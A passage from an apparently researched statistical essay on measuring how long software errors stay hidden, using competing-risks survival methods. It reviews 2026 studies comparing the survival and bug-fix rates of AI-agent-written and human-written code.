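People look equally hard for errors in all three rows. The mean latency falls because the errors that take longest to find are the most likely to disappear before anyone finds them. The Kaplan–Meier curve is the same in every row and implies that people eventually find every error.

The replacement rate adds to the detection hazard, just as the growth rate did. If work also doubles every 6 months, the observed mean in the second row drops from 10 months to 4.6. The truncation-adjusted likelihood would correct for the growth but return 10 months instead of the true mean of 20, because errors in replaced work never enter a list of found errors.

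The shorter latency is partly a real benefit. An error usually stops doing harm when the work is replaced, even if nobody knew about it. In the second row, errors stay in use for 10 months on average instead of 20. But half of them are never found, so nobody corrects the decisions that relied on them.

This assumes that the new version does not repeat the error. Whether that is true depends on what counts as replacement. Gurov put the median life of a line at 3.0 years if it lasts through moves and rewrites until it is deleted, but at 1.3 years if any move or rewrite ends it. If lines are replaced at a constant rate, these medians imply monthly replacement rates of 1.9% and 4.4%. With a detection hazard of 5% a month, people would find 72% of errors before replacement in the first case and 53% in the second. Tracing tools often treat an edited line as new, so an error that survives a rewrite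 may appear younger than it is.

If AI tools make rewriting easier, people could replace work sooner, and latency would appear to fall. There is no clear sign of this yet. Rahman and colleagues found that code attributed to AI agents was not modified sooner than human-written code in the same projects.

#### The Fine–Gray model

An analyst who wants to compare two kinds of work can model either quantity. A Cox regression on the cause-specific hazard compares how hard people look. The Fine–Gray model compares cumulative incidence, using a quantity called the subdistribution hazard:

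*λ*(*t*) = −d log(1 − *F*₁(*t*)) / d*t*.

The denominator of the subdistribution rate, *λ*(*t*), is an at-risk group that includes errors in replaced work, although nobody can find them any more. Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, show that *λ*(*t*) equals the cause-specific hazard times the share of this group whose work is still in place.

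In the constant-rate example, the subdistribution hazard after 12 months is 2.3% a month when teams replace 5% of work a month, and 0.6% when they replace 15%. A Fine–Gray comparison would therefore correctly show fewer finds in the faster-replaced work. The difference doesn't come from reviewers' effort, because the detection hazard is 5% a month in both cases. The ratio of the two subdistribution hazards also falls from 1 at the start to about a quarter after a year, so a single hazard ratio describes it poorly.

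Counting replaced work as still at risk is a mistake when estimating the cause-specific hazard. Gurov's early models accidentally counted rewritten lines as still at risk of deletion for three years on average, which distorted the estimated effects.

#### Choosing the question

*Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) stresses that competing events are part of the question, not something to adjust for afterwards. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the risk of an event in the world as it is from the risk if the competing event were eliminated. Replaced work counts as censored only when estimating the second risk. When estimating the first, its outcome is known, since nobody will find an error in work that no longer exists.

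*FIXME* (2022), a study of comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, treated a comment as censored when developers deleted its whole file. Its survival curves therefore estimate how long comments would last if nobody deleted files. That can be a sensible estimate, but it requires an assumption about how long the deleted comments would otherwise have lasted.

### Tsiatis's proof

The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 45% within 12 months would be correct for a world without replacement if replacement were unrelated to how soon people would have found the errors. Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that data on only whichever came first, replacement or discovery, can never confirm that the two are unrelated.

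Suppose that, for each error, *Y*₁ is the age at which people would find it if nobody replaced the work, and *Y*₂ is the age at which the team would replace the work if nobody found the error. The data show only the smaller of the two ages and whether it was *Y*₁ or *Y*₂. Let *H*(*t*₁, *t*₂) be the probability that *Y*₁ is greater than *t*₁ and *Y*₂ is greater than *t*₂.

The errors that people find at age *t* are those with *Y*₁ equal to *t* and *Y*₂ greater than *t*. Their density is

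*q*₁(*t*) = −∂*H*/∂*t*₁, evaluated at *t*₁ = *t*₂ = *t*.

The density of replacements, *q*₂(*t*), has the same formula with *t*₂ in place of *t*₁. Both densities depend only on how *H* behaves where the two ages are equal. The analyst wants *H*(*t*, 0), the probability that an error would still be unfound at age *t* if the work were not replaced. Except at *t* = 0, this curve lies outside the region the data cover.

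Tsiatis then builds a second model in which the two ages are independent. Dividing *q*₁ and *q*₂ by S(*t*) = *H*(*t*, *t*) gives the cause-specific hazards *h*₁ and *h*₂, which the second model uses as the hazards of its two ages. In that model, the probability that neither event has happened by age *t* is exp(−∫(*h*₁ + *h*₂)), which equals S(*t*) because *h*₁ + *h*₂ is the total hazard in the first model. The density of finds is *h*₁(*t*) S(*t*), which equals *q*₁(*t*), and the density of replacements is likewise *q*₂(*t*).

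A model in which the two ages are independent therefore fits the data perfectly, however strongly they are actually related. A larger sample does not help, and Tsiatis warns that a good fit is not evidence of independence.

Assuming that the risks are independent can produce a large error. In Tsiatis's numerical example, 67% of cases would escape the first risk up to age 4 if it were the only risk. The calculation that assumes independence gives 57% or 30%, depending on how strongly the risks are related.

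The team that replaces 5% of its work a month would record the same data in each of these three situations:

| What would have happened to errors in replaced work | Found within 12 months without replacement | Mean latency without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| people were just about to find them | 70% | 10 months |
| people would have found them as fast as other errors of the same age | 45% | 20 months |
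| nobody would ever have found them | 35% | undefined, since half are never found |

The last row is a never-found share of 50%, which a team could not distinguish from replacement that is unrelated to errors.

### Peterson's bounds

Even without knowing how the two events are related, an analyst can set limits on the answer. Lindqvist (2006), in *Competing Risks*, gives the bounds that Peterson derived. If *G*₁(*t*) is the share of errors that people would find by age *t* without replacement, and *F*₂(*t*) is the cumulative incidence of replacement, then

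*F*₁(*t*) ≤ *G*₁(*t*) ≤ *F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*).

At the lower bound, people would have found none of the errors in replaced work by age *t*, and at the upper bound, all of them. The bounds for the auditor's planted errors are as follows.

| Quarters of age | Lower bound | Estimate assuming independence | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 30% | 36% | 75% |
| 3 | 35% | 49% | 85% |

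The first two figures in the top row are equal because the calculation treats all replacements as happening at the end of the quarter.

The gap between the bounds always equals the share of errors in replaced work, so it is 50 percentage points after three quarters. If only 5% of a team's errors were in replaced work, the gap would be 5 points and the team could largely ignore the problem.

Not every curve between the bounds is possible. Lindqvist cites a result by Crowder that *G*₁(*t*) − *F*₁(*t*) never falls as *t* increases. If people would have found 50% of the planted errors in the first quarter, this difference is 30 points by then, so they would have found at least 65% by the third quarter.

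Assuming a shape for the curve narrows the range further. In the constant-rate example with 5% replacement, if the hazard without replacement is also constant, it must be between 5% and 10% a month, so the mean latency is between 10 and 20 months. Lindqvist points out that independence gives the lowest possible hazard, which is the most optimistic estimate for an engineer worried about machines failing. It is the most pessimistic estimate for a team that wants to find its errors, because a lower hazard means errors take longer to find.

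Lindqvist also describes a case in which the average for found errors would be right. Maintenance crews replace parts that show signs of trouble, so replacement and failure are related. But if a part gives a warning before it fails, and the crew's chance of noticing it does not depend on when the part would have failed, the failures that still happen have the same distribution of ages as they would without maintenance. Code could behave similarly if programmers rewrote suspicious functions just before somebody would have reported a bug. In the example, the true mean would then be 10 months. If programmers noticed the warning signs of quick errors more often than those of slow ones, the average for found errors would no longer be right.

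### Trying different strengths of dependence

Peterson's bounds include extreme cases that an analyst may consider implausible. A sensitivity analysis tries a range of milder cases. It relates the time until an error is found to the time until the work is replaced using a copula, a function that describes how two quantities are related separately from how each is distributed. *Identifiability and Estimation of Marginal Survival Functions for Dependent Competing Risks* (Zheng and Klein, 1996) shows that if the copula is known, the data are enough to determine what the discovery curve would be if no work were replaced.

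One plausible source of dependence is attention. If some parts of a program get more attention than others, people may both find errors and rewrite code sooner in those parts. Suppose attention multiplies both hazards by the same factor, which varies between work items according to a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance *δ*. Lindqvist's formula for this model, applied to the example with 5% detection and 5% replacement, gives

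*G*₁(*t*) = 1 − [(1 + exp(0.1*δt*)) / 2]^(−1/*δ*).

The table gives the strength of the relationship as Kendall's tau. For two errors picked at random, tau is the probability that the one people would find first is also in the work the team would replace first, minus the probability that it is in the work the team would replace second.

| *δ* | Kendall's tau | Found within 12 months without replacement | Median latency without replacement (months) |
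|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.33 | 40% | 17.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 13.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 50% | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 54% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 59% | 9.7 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 67% | 7.8 |

The same copula extends to *δ* = −0.5, though *δ* is then no longer a variance. This value represents the case where work with slow-to-find errors tends to be replaced early. Assuming that tau is between 0 and 0.5 puts the median latency between about 10 and 14 months. Peterson's bounds alone allow a median as low as 7 months and set no upper limit.

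The range is hard to choose. *Dependent censoring based on copulas* (2021) notes that the strength of the dependence is often unknown and can greatly affect the result. It shows that data can determine this strength if the analyst assumes suitable families of curves for the two ages. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) reaches a similar result for models that include measured characteristics of each case. Neither result contradicts Tsiatis's proof, because that proof makes no assumption about the shape of the curves, as *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter for Marginal Survival Inference* (2026) points out.

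But the data cannot test the added assumptions. Lindqvist shows this with the dependent model from Tsiatis's numerical example. An analyst can estimate every parameter in that model and in an independent model that fits the data equally well, but the two models give different curves for how long errors would take to be found if work were never replaced.

A team can still replace work after finding an error in it, so the records for found errors may include both dates. Statisticians call this semi-competing risks. *Conditional copula graphic estimator for semi-competing risks data* (2026) extends the copula method to such data and lets the dependence between the two times vary with measured characteristics. The later date is useful evidence only if the discovery did not cause the replacement. If a team rewrites a module because somebody found a bug in it, the dates will look related even if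 they would otherwise have been independent.

### Weighting by the causes of replacement

If a team knows why it replaces work, it can correct its estimate for those reasons. Suppose there are 100 errors in files that reviewers have flagged and 100 in other files. Before anyone looks for errors, the team replaces work containing 80 of the errors in flagged files and 20 of those in other files. Reviewers then find 10 of the 20 errors left in flagged files and 8 of the 80 left in other files.

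Reviewers found 18% of the 100 remaining errors, 10 in flagged files and 8 in other files. But flagged files are under-represented because the team replaced most of them. Each remaining error in a flagged file therefore stands for five original errors, and each of the others stands for 1.25. With these weights, reviewers found 10 × 5 + 8 × 1.25 = 60 of the 200 original errors, or 30%. This is the share they would have found if the team had replaced nothing, provided that the flag captures everything relevant.

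*Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial* (Robins and Finkelstein, 2000) applies this method to a trial in which many patients switched or stopped treatment. It counts each of these patients as censored at that moment and weights the others using health measurements taken during the trial.

According to Young and colleagues, the method requires that replacement be unrelated to when people would have found the errors, among items with the same measured history. Some items with each history must also stay in place. If the team had replaced every flagged file, no weight could make up for the missing data. Measurements from the start of an item's life are often not enough, because later complaints can lead to both a rewrite and the discovery of an error.

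Gurov's results suggest that weighting would work better for some kinds of replacement than for others. Using up to 196 features known when a line was written, the models ranked lines within a project by their risk of a small, local edit. They ordered 71% of comparable pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. For removal with a whole file or in a large edit, they ordered only about 55% correctly. Such removals usually follow a decision about a module or product feature, so they may have little to do with errors in a particular line. If so, treating them as censored does little harm. But a team may also delete a module because it keeps failing, and the features in Gurov's models might not reflect that.

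*Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring* (Scharfstein and Robins, 2002) combines the two approaches by adjusting for the measured causes of censoring and then testing how much the result would change if unmeasured causes also mattered.

Unlike medical researchers, a software team can also audit a random sample of replaced items as they were on the day of replacement, because version control keeps the old code. If the team finds many more errors per item than in a similar audit of work that stayed in place, replacement is probably not independent of errors. The audit still can't show when those errors would have been found if the work had not been replaced, because an auditor looking for errors may find in an hour what users would have taken years to notice.

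## Are errors in AI-written work found later than errors in human-written work?

Nobody appears to have measured this directly. Studies published in 2026 compare AI-written and human-written code by how soon people change it, how often they fix bugs in it, or how many of its bugs they have traced so far. The most relevant ones suggest that AI-written code needs more bug fixes per line in its first months than human-written code, and that these fixes do not come noticeably later. None of these studies lasted long enough to show whether the errors that take longest to find take even longer in AI-written code.

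### Newer work has had less time for its errors to come to light

AI-written work tends to be newer than human-written work, which distorts simple comparisons. Suppose one item in ten contains an error, whoever wrote it, and all errors have a constant hazard and a mean latency of 12 months. Over a team's 24-month record, its human-written work is spread evenly, while its AI-written work doubles every 6 months.

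| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Average follow-up (months) | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| Share of errors found so far | 57% | 39% |
| Items with a known error | 5.7% | 3.9% |
| Mean latency of found errors (months) | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Items at least 12 months old with an error found in their first 12 months | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The probability that the team has found an error that is *a* months old is 1 − exp(−*a*/12). Averaging this over evenly spread ages from 0 to 24 months gives 57%. The average for AI-written work is only 39% because most of that work is recent.

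An analyst who looked only at known errors would wrongly conclude that AI-written work has about a third fewer errors and that people find them faster. The last row removes the difference by comparing items at the same age, but it leaves out the 80% of AI-written items that are less than 12 months old.

This kind of reversal can occur in real data. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. By the end, later commits had changed or removed 24% of the lines from AI agents and 34% of the human-written lines. But among lines of the same age in the same repository, the rate of change or removal was 11% higher for agent lines, although the difference was not statistically significant. The agent lines were younger on average, which probably explains part of the reversal.

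### Two studies without an adjustment for follow-up

For each human bug fix in their census of code repositories, Khosravani and Mockus checked whether an AI tool had made the previous commit to the same file. They divided the share of fixes that followed an AI commit by AI's share of all commits in the project. The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, both open-source tools. If an AI tool made 10% of a project's commits, a ratio of 0.33 would mean that only 3.3% of the human bug fixes followed one of them. Khosravani and Mockus take these low ratios as evidence against the idea that AI commits introduce more defects.

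They describe no adjustment for follow-up time, and ratios this low could occur even if AI and human error rates were equal. In the example above, people have found 39% of AI errors and 57% of human errors, which gives a ratio of 0.68 if AI's share of commits is small. If the amount of AI-written work doubles every 3 months, people have found only 26% of its errors, and the ratio is 0.46.

The ratio also leaves out bugs that AI tools fixed. Xia and Miller found that agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines. If the same were true here, and people fixed nearly all the bugs in human-written code, the two ratios would fall by half, to 0.34 and 0.23.

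Khosravani and Mockus call this their weakest evidence on quality. Their data lack between 15% and 46% of recent commits, so the previous commit they observed was often not the actual previous one. They checked their method against line-by-line tracing on 357 pairs of files and fixes, and in 99% of them the two methods agreed on whether an AI tool was responsible. But the methods attributed only 2.0% and 1.1% of the pairs to AI, about seven and four pairs, so almost all of the agreement is on human commits.

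Their other results on quality are mixed. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For Aider the figures were 0.17% and 0.90%, but for OpenHands the AI rate was higher, at 1.38% against 1.03%. In 18 of 20 projects, bug fixes became a larger share of all commits after the project adopted Claude Code. This might reflect more errors or faster detection. People may also have used the tool mainly to fix bugs, since 55% of Claude Code's own commits mentioned a bug fix, compared with 42% of human commits.

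#### What a "quarter" means

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from AI agents with the same number from people, all in Python projects. It traced later bug fixes back to the pull requests that introduced the bugs. The share of agent pull requests that introduced a bug fell significantly between the second and third quarters. The paper suggests that developers had learned the agents' strengths and weaknesses, or that the agents had improved.

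Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided the time between each repository's first and most recent agent pull requests into four equal quarters, so one repository's third quarter can come before another's first. Within a repository, each quarter has less follow-up than the one before, and the researchers describe no adjustment for this.

Suppose a repository's agent pull requests run from 20 May to 20 November 2025, and data collection and tracing both ended on the last day. With a constant hazard and a mean latency of 12 months, people would have found 35% of the errors from the first quarter of that period, 27% from the second, 17% from the third and 6% from the fourth. The share of pull requests with a known bug would fall steadily even if the agents never improved.

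The results do not match this pattern well. The only significant change was between the second and third quarters, but a lack of follow-up should also have caused a large drop between the third and fourth. Lack of follow-up probably doesn't explain the whole fall, but the fall is still weak evidence that the agents' work got better.

The comparison between agents and people is more reliable because the human pull requests came from the same repositories and quarters, so they had similar follow-up. Agent pull requests introduced bugs slightly less often in every quarter, but the difference was significant only in the fourth, where it was still very small.

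### Comparing work of the same age

Survival analysis handles unequal follow-up by comparing errors of the same age in the two groups. The simplest method is the log-rank test. For example, an auditor could plant 100 errors in AI-written work and 100 in human-written work, then use the test to compare how quickly a team finds them.

| Month | Unfound at start, AI | Unfound at start, human | Found, AI | Found, human | Expected AI finds if the hazards were equal |
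|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 80 | 70 | 16 | 21 | 19.7 |
| 3 | 64 | 49 | 13 | 15 | 15.9 |

At the start of the second month, 80 of the 150 unfound errors are in AI-written work. If people found both kinds at the same rate, about 80/150 of that month's 37 finds, or 19.7, would be AI errors. Adding up the same calculation for all three months gives 60.6 AI errors, but the team finds 49. Chance typically shifts this total by about 4.7, and the shortfall of 11.6 is about 2.5 times that. Chance alone would produce a difference that big about once in 80 times.

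The test handles censoring the same way the Kaplan–Meier method does, so new work doesn't look better just because it is new. It also needs the same data, including the unfound errors.

A log-rank test on pooled data can still mislead if AI-written and human-written lines are distributed differently across projects. Suppose two repositories are the same size, and people modify 40% of the lines in the busy one and 10% in the quiet one, whoever wrote them. If AI wrote 80% of the busy repository and 20% of the quiet one, people will have modified 34% of the AI lines and 16% of the human lines, only because more of the AI lines are in the busy repository.

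#### The stratified Cox model

Rahman and colleagues used the log-rank test to compare survival curves, but based their main result on a method that compares lines only within the same repository. The lines whose modification they tracked came from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories. About half the pull requests came from AI agents. The model for the hazard of modification in repository *r* is

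*hᵣ*(*t*) = *h*₀*ᵣ*(*t*) × exp(*β*₁ × agent + *β*₂ × log(1 + lines added) + *β*₃ × log(1 + files changed)),

where "agent" is 1 for a line from an agent's pull request and 0 for a human one. Each repository has its own baseline hazard, *h*₀*ᵣ*(*t*), which can take any shape. The other two terms adjust for the size of the pull request. The hazard ratio is exp(*β*₁), and a value below 1 means that people modify agent lines at a lower rate than human lines of the same age.

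The model can estimate this ratio without an estimate of the baseline hazard. Each time somebody modifies a line, the model compares that line with every line in the same repository still unmodified at the same age. Suppose three agent lines and one human line remain, all from pull requests of equal size. If the hazard ratio were 1, the next line to change would have a 75% chance of being an agent line. If it were 0.5, the chance would be (3 × 0.5)/(3 × 0.5 + 1), or 60%. The software chooses the coefficients that make the actual sequence of changes most probable.

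Rahman and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 0.93. By the end of 2025, people had modified 28.0% of agent-written lines and 34.5% of human-written lines, with each pull request weighted equally.

#### Checking whether the ratio is constant

The Cox model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the hazard ratio is the same at every age. Analysts test this with Schoenfeld residuals. In the example with four lines and a hazard ratio of 0.5, the probability under the model that the next line to change is an agent line is 0.60. If an agent line changes next, the residual is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, and if the human line changes, it is −0.60. When the assumption holds, the residuals average about zero at every age. A trend in the residuals with age means that the hazard ratio changes as the lines get older.

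The assumption of a constant hazard ratio failed in this study. The ratio was 1.01 in the first 14 days, 0.85 from day 14 to day 90, and 0.65 afterwards. The overall figure of 0.83 is an average of these, so it depends on how long the study lasted. If the study had stopped after two weeks, the ratio would have been 1.01, which is almost no difference.

Restricted mean survival time avoids this problem. It is the average time an error stays hidden within a fixed period, which equals the area under the survival curve over that period. For the planted errors, counting each find at the end of its month, the restricted mean over three months is 1 + 0.80 + 0.64 = 2.44 months for AI-written work and 1 + 0.70 + 0.49 = 2.19 months for human-written work. Within the first three months, the AI errors stay hidden about a week longer on average.

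Rahman and colleagues found that lines written by AI agents stayed unmodified 0.8 days longer than human-written lines within the first 90 days, and 2.2 days longer within the first 150, but neither difference was statistically significant. They chose 150 days because they had observed every line for at least that long.

This result is compatible with the significant hazard ratio because the two measures weight the data differently. Agent code lasted longer mainly after day 90, and the restricted means cover only the first 150 days, which leaves out most of that period. The interval for the hazard ratio also assumes that pull requests are independent, while the intervals for the restricted means come from resampling whole repositories, which allows for similarities between pull requests in the same project.

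### Why the hazard ratio moves

The result depends on several choices that another researcher could reasonably make differently.

| Comparison with human-written lines | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All agents, each pull request weighted equally | 0.83 | 0.75 to 0.93 |
| All agents, each line weighted equally | 0.91 | 0.69 to 1.20 |
| Only pull requests merged from 16 May 2025 | 0.70 | 0.57 to 0.84 |
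| OpenAI Codex | 0.69 | 0.57 to 0.84 |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.94 |
| Devin | 0.96 | 0.82 to 1.11 |
| Claude Code | 1.66 | 0.81 to 3.41 |
| Cursor | 1.81 | 0.91 to 3.60 |

Weighting matters because a few pull requests are enormous. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a repository with 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. People have modified 91% of the human code if each line counts equally, but 1% if each pull request does. In the real data, a single pull request contains 42% of the lines from Devin, an agent its maker markets as an autonomous software engineer.

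Both weightings are sensible, one for describing the typical pull request and the other for describing the typical line. To learn how long errors stay hidden, an analyst would need to weight errors equally. Weighting by line count does this only if errors are spread evenly over the lines.

The merge date matters because the agents arrived at different times. The median merge date was 18 June 2025 for pull requests from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, and 9 April for human pull requests. Agent lines therefore usually reached 90 days old in autumn, while human lines did so in summer. If developers rewrote less old code in the autumn, agent code would appear to last longer.

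Rahman and colleagues tried to remove this effect by comparing only lines merged into the same repository in the same month. The hazard ratio for these four agents rose from 0.76 to 0.96, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.24. But only 128 of the 657 combinations of repository and month contained both agent and human code, so the comparison can neither confirm nor rule out a difference.

Combining the agents also hides differences between them. Copilot and Codex account for the lower rate of modification, while Devin's code was modified about as often as human code. The estimated rates for Cursor and Claude Code are higher than for human code, but they come from only 44 and 31 pull requests. All the agent pull requests date from before August 2025, so the results may not apply to newer agents.

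In a later re-analysis, Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the comparison. For the four agents that developers supervise, the difference varied in size but almost never changed direction. For Devin, the result depended on how they calculated the margin of error. When they compared code across repositories and treated each line as independent, 15 of 22 versions showed people modifying Devin's code sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, only 3 of 22 did, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.

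### A modification need not correct an error

A line may stay unchanged because it is correct or because nobody has noticed that it is wrong, so even a precise hazard ratio for modification would not tell us how long errors take to be found.

Rahman and colleagues therefore examined the commit messages for changes to the lines. They reasoned that if agent code lasted only because its defects were found later, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes to it. Fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agent code and 32.5% of those that modified human code, which was not a clear difference. They saw no sign within the study period that defects in agent code are found later.

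This test can detect late-surfacing errors only if they appear before the study ends. Unmodified lines had a median follow-up of about 7 months. The table shows the share of bug fixes that different error rates and latencies would produce after 7 months. It assumes a constant hazard, a mean latency of 12 months for human errors, and the same rate of other changes in both groups.

| Errors in agent code, relative to human code | Mean latency in agent code (months) | Bug fixes as a share of changes to agent code |
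|---|---|---|
| same number | 12 | 32.5% |
| same number | 24 | 21.6% |
| 15% more | 12 | 35.6% |
| twice as many | 24 | 35.5% |

The observed 35.6% is evidence against agent code having the same number of errors as human code but with each taking twice as long to find, because that would have produced far fewer fixes. But it fits two other explanations equally well: agent code has slightly more errors, found at the usual speed, or it has twice as many errors, which take twice as long to find.

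The classification is also uncertain. Rahman and colleagues sorted the commits by keywords such as "fix" and "bug". They later compared this kind of method with labels that people had assigned by hand and found poor agreement, with a score of 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Language models scored 0.69 to 0.72, about the same as agreement between two people.

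### Time until a bug fix

Xia and Miller came closer to measuring detection by estimating the time until a bug fix changed a line. They compared lines within the same repository and adjusted for file type. Bug fixes changed agent-written lines at about one and a half times the rate for human-written lines (hazard ratio 1.51, interval 1.06 to 2.16). Treating other changes as competing events gave a similar figure. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines.

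A higher rate of fixes per line can mean more errors, faster detection or both. If agent code had 50% more errors but people found them after the same delays, the gap between the two cumulative curves would keep widening as long as people kept finding errors. In Xia and Miller's graph of corrective changes, the agent curve instead rises above the human curve early and then runs roughly parallel to it. This suggests that most of the extra fixes came soon after merging, either because agent code had more errors that are quick to find or because people found the same errors sooner. However, Xia and Miller found no significant difference between the hazard ratios before and after day 21, so the evidence for this pattern is weak.

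Agents made close to half of the repairs to agent code, so repairs may also have been faster there, and faster repair would look like faster detection. The result also depends on how researchers identify fixes. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, whether agent code appeared to need more corrections depended on how they classified commits.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) compares pull requests over equal periods by including only those that researchers could observe for a full 30 days after merging. This excluded about half of those from Claude Code. Within 30 days, 4.5% of agent pull requests and 2.6% of human ones had a confirmed follow-up fix. In both groups, half of these fixes came in the first week. The timing was therefore similar for errors fixed within a month, but a 30-day window provides little evidence about errors that last a year.

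All these studies measure time from when the code is merged, so they leave out errors that reviewers caught before the merge. This could affect the comparison, because teams may review AI-written and human-written code differently. Xia and Miller found that agent code needed more changes, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. If a project skips review, people find errors after the merge that reviewers would have found within hours.

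#### A direct measurement without a comparison

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured the time from the change that introduced a defect to the change that repaired it. Across 212 such pairs of changes from 35 open-source projects, the median was 88 days, the mean 158 and the maximum 1,215. In 129 cases, the test for the defect failed because the program gave a wrong result without reporting an error.

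The list contains only defects that were introduced, found and repaired between 2021 and 2026, so it is right-truncated like the others. Patel and colleagues do not compare the delays for AI-written and human-written changes.

The researchers gave the original tasks to eleven AI models and tested whether their solutions contained the same defects. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without the later defect. About three-quarters of the successful solutions therefore failed the tests for that defect. When the researchers described the defect in advance, the average success rate rose to 91.2%.

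This suggests that AI models can make the same kinds of slow-to-find errors as people. It does not show that AI models make these errors more often, because Patel and colleagues chose only tasks on which the original author had made the error.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* has a different limitation because it checked only the latest version of each project. A problem introduced last week and one introduced last year could both count as surviving, so the share that survives depends on how recent the commits are as well as how quickly developers remove problems.

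### Mislabelled authors and mistraced bugs

It is often unclear who wrote a piece of code. Rahman and colleagues inspected the history of a sample of pull requests attributed to agents and found that the agent had made substantial changes in 87% of those in their study. The share was 98% for Devin and 83% for the other agents, whose users more often wrote some of the code themselves. Excluding the pull requests that turned out to be human work hardly changed the hazard ratio.

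The human group may be less reliable because AI assistance often leaves no trace. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in one dataset, but only 28,154 when searching for its official account alone. A researcher who searched only for that account would count most of the AI commits as human.

Randomly mislabelling errors as human or AI makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose people find 50% of errors in human-written work within 6 months, but 38% in AI-written work. If 13% of the errors labelled AI are really human and 20% of those labelled human are really AI, the observed figures will be 47.6% and 39.6%. The difference shrinks from 12 percentage points to 8. Xia and Miller likewise expect hidden AI use to make their estimated differences too small.

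Labelling errors that depend on the type of work are harder to predict. Khosravani and Mockus found that new features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests whose titles gave a type, but only 21% of the commits it made directly. Bug fixes made up 27% of those pull requests and 46% of the commits. A study that finds AI code through pull requests will therefore examine a different mix of work from one that searches commits, even for the same agent. If errors in new features take longer to find than errors in bug fixes, the two studies could reach different conclusions about that agent.

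Identifying which change caused a bug is also difficult. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, tested the tracing algorithm SZZ on four collections of bugs whose origins were known. Between 41% and 49% of the commits it identified as causes were correct, and it found 58% to 68% of the commits that had introduced the bugs. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite similar figures, 39% and 67%, for the version they used.

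If SZZ picks the wrong commit as the source of a bug, the bug may be assigned the wrong author as well as the wrong date. Suppose 40% of the commits it picks are correct and the rest are spread over AI and human commits in proportion to their numbers. If AI commits are a small share of the total and cause bugs at twice the usual rate, they will appear to cause them at only 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 times the usual rate.

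The mistakes may not be random, however. SZZ has nothing to trace when a repair only added lines, such as a missing check on a program's input. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe an earlier study by Tambon and others of 333 bugs in AI-written code, which found that overlooked special cases were among the most common. Developers also rated these among the hardest to find and fix. Those bugs came from older models, but if newer models produce similar ones, SZZ would tend to miss some of the errors in AI-written code that take longest to find.

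Risse and Böhme's tracing method uses an AI agent to read the repair and search the history of the affected files. On recent Linux fixes, 81% of the commits it identified as the source of an error were correct, compared with 54% for SZZ. It can also trace repairs that only add lines, so applying it to both AI-written and human-written code would give more reliable dates for when already-fixed errors were introduced.

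## How can slower detection be told apart from fewer errors?

Suppose a team found 600 errors in last year's work within 12 months of finishing it, but only 300 in this year's work by the same age. The team may have made half as many errors this year, or it may have made just as many and found half as large a share of them. Both would produce the same count, so a method that relies on that count, such as the chain ladder, will underestimate this year's errors if detection has slowed. To tell which happened, the team needs evidence about errors that nobody has found.

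### Why counts of found errors are not enough

Let *λ* be the expected number of errors in a batch of work and *p* the probability that people find an error by a given age. If people find each error independently of the others, the number of found errors follows

finds ~ Poisson(*λ* × *p*).

Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, model recorded tuberculosis cases in Brazil using the expected number of cases, *λ*, and the share that reach the official register, *p*. The recorded count depends only on the product of the two. A team that makes 1,000 errors and finds 30% of them will on average record 300, and so will a team that makes 500 and finds 60%. More data of the same kind do not help. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) explains that all values of *λ* and *p* with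 the same product fit the data equally well.

At first, the timing of the finds does little to help tell slower detection from fewer errors. If the hazard is constant, 500 errors with a mean latency of 12 months lead to about 111 finds in the first three months, and 1,000 errors with a mean of 24 months lead to about 118. That difference of about 7 is smaller than the 10 or 11 by which chance alone typically shifts such counts.

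Knowing the volume of work does not separate slower detection from fewer errors either. If the team finished 10,000 items in each year, the errors it found fell from 6% of items to 3%, but errors per item may have changed too, for example because the team switched to a better AI tool. A regression on who wrote each item has the same weakness, because AI authorship could change how many errors an item contains, how easily people find them, or both. Stoner and colleagues warn that their model cannot automatically identify which of the two a variable affects, so the analyst has to decide.

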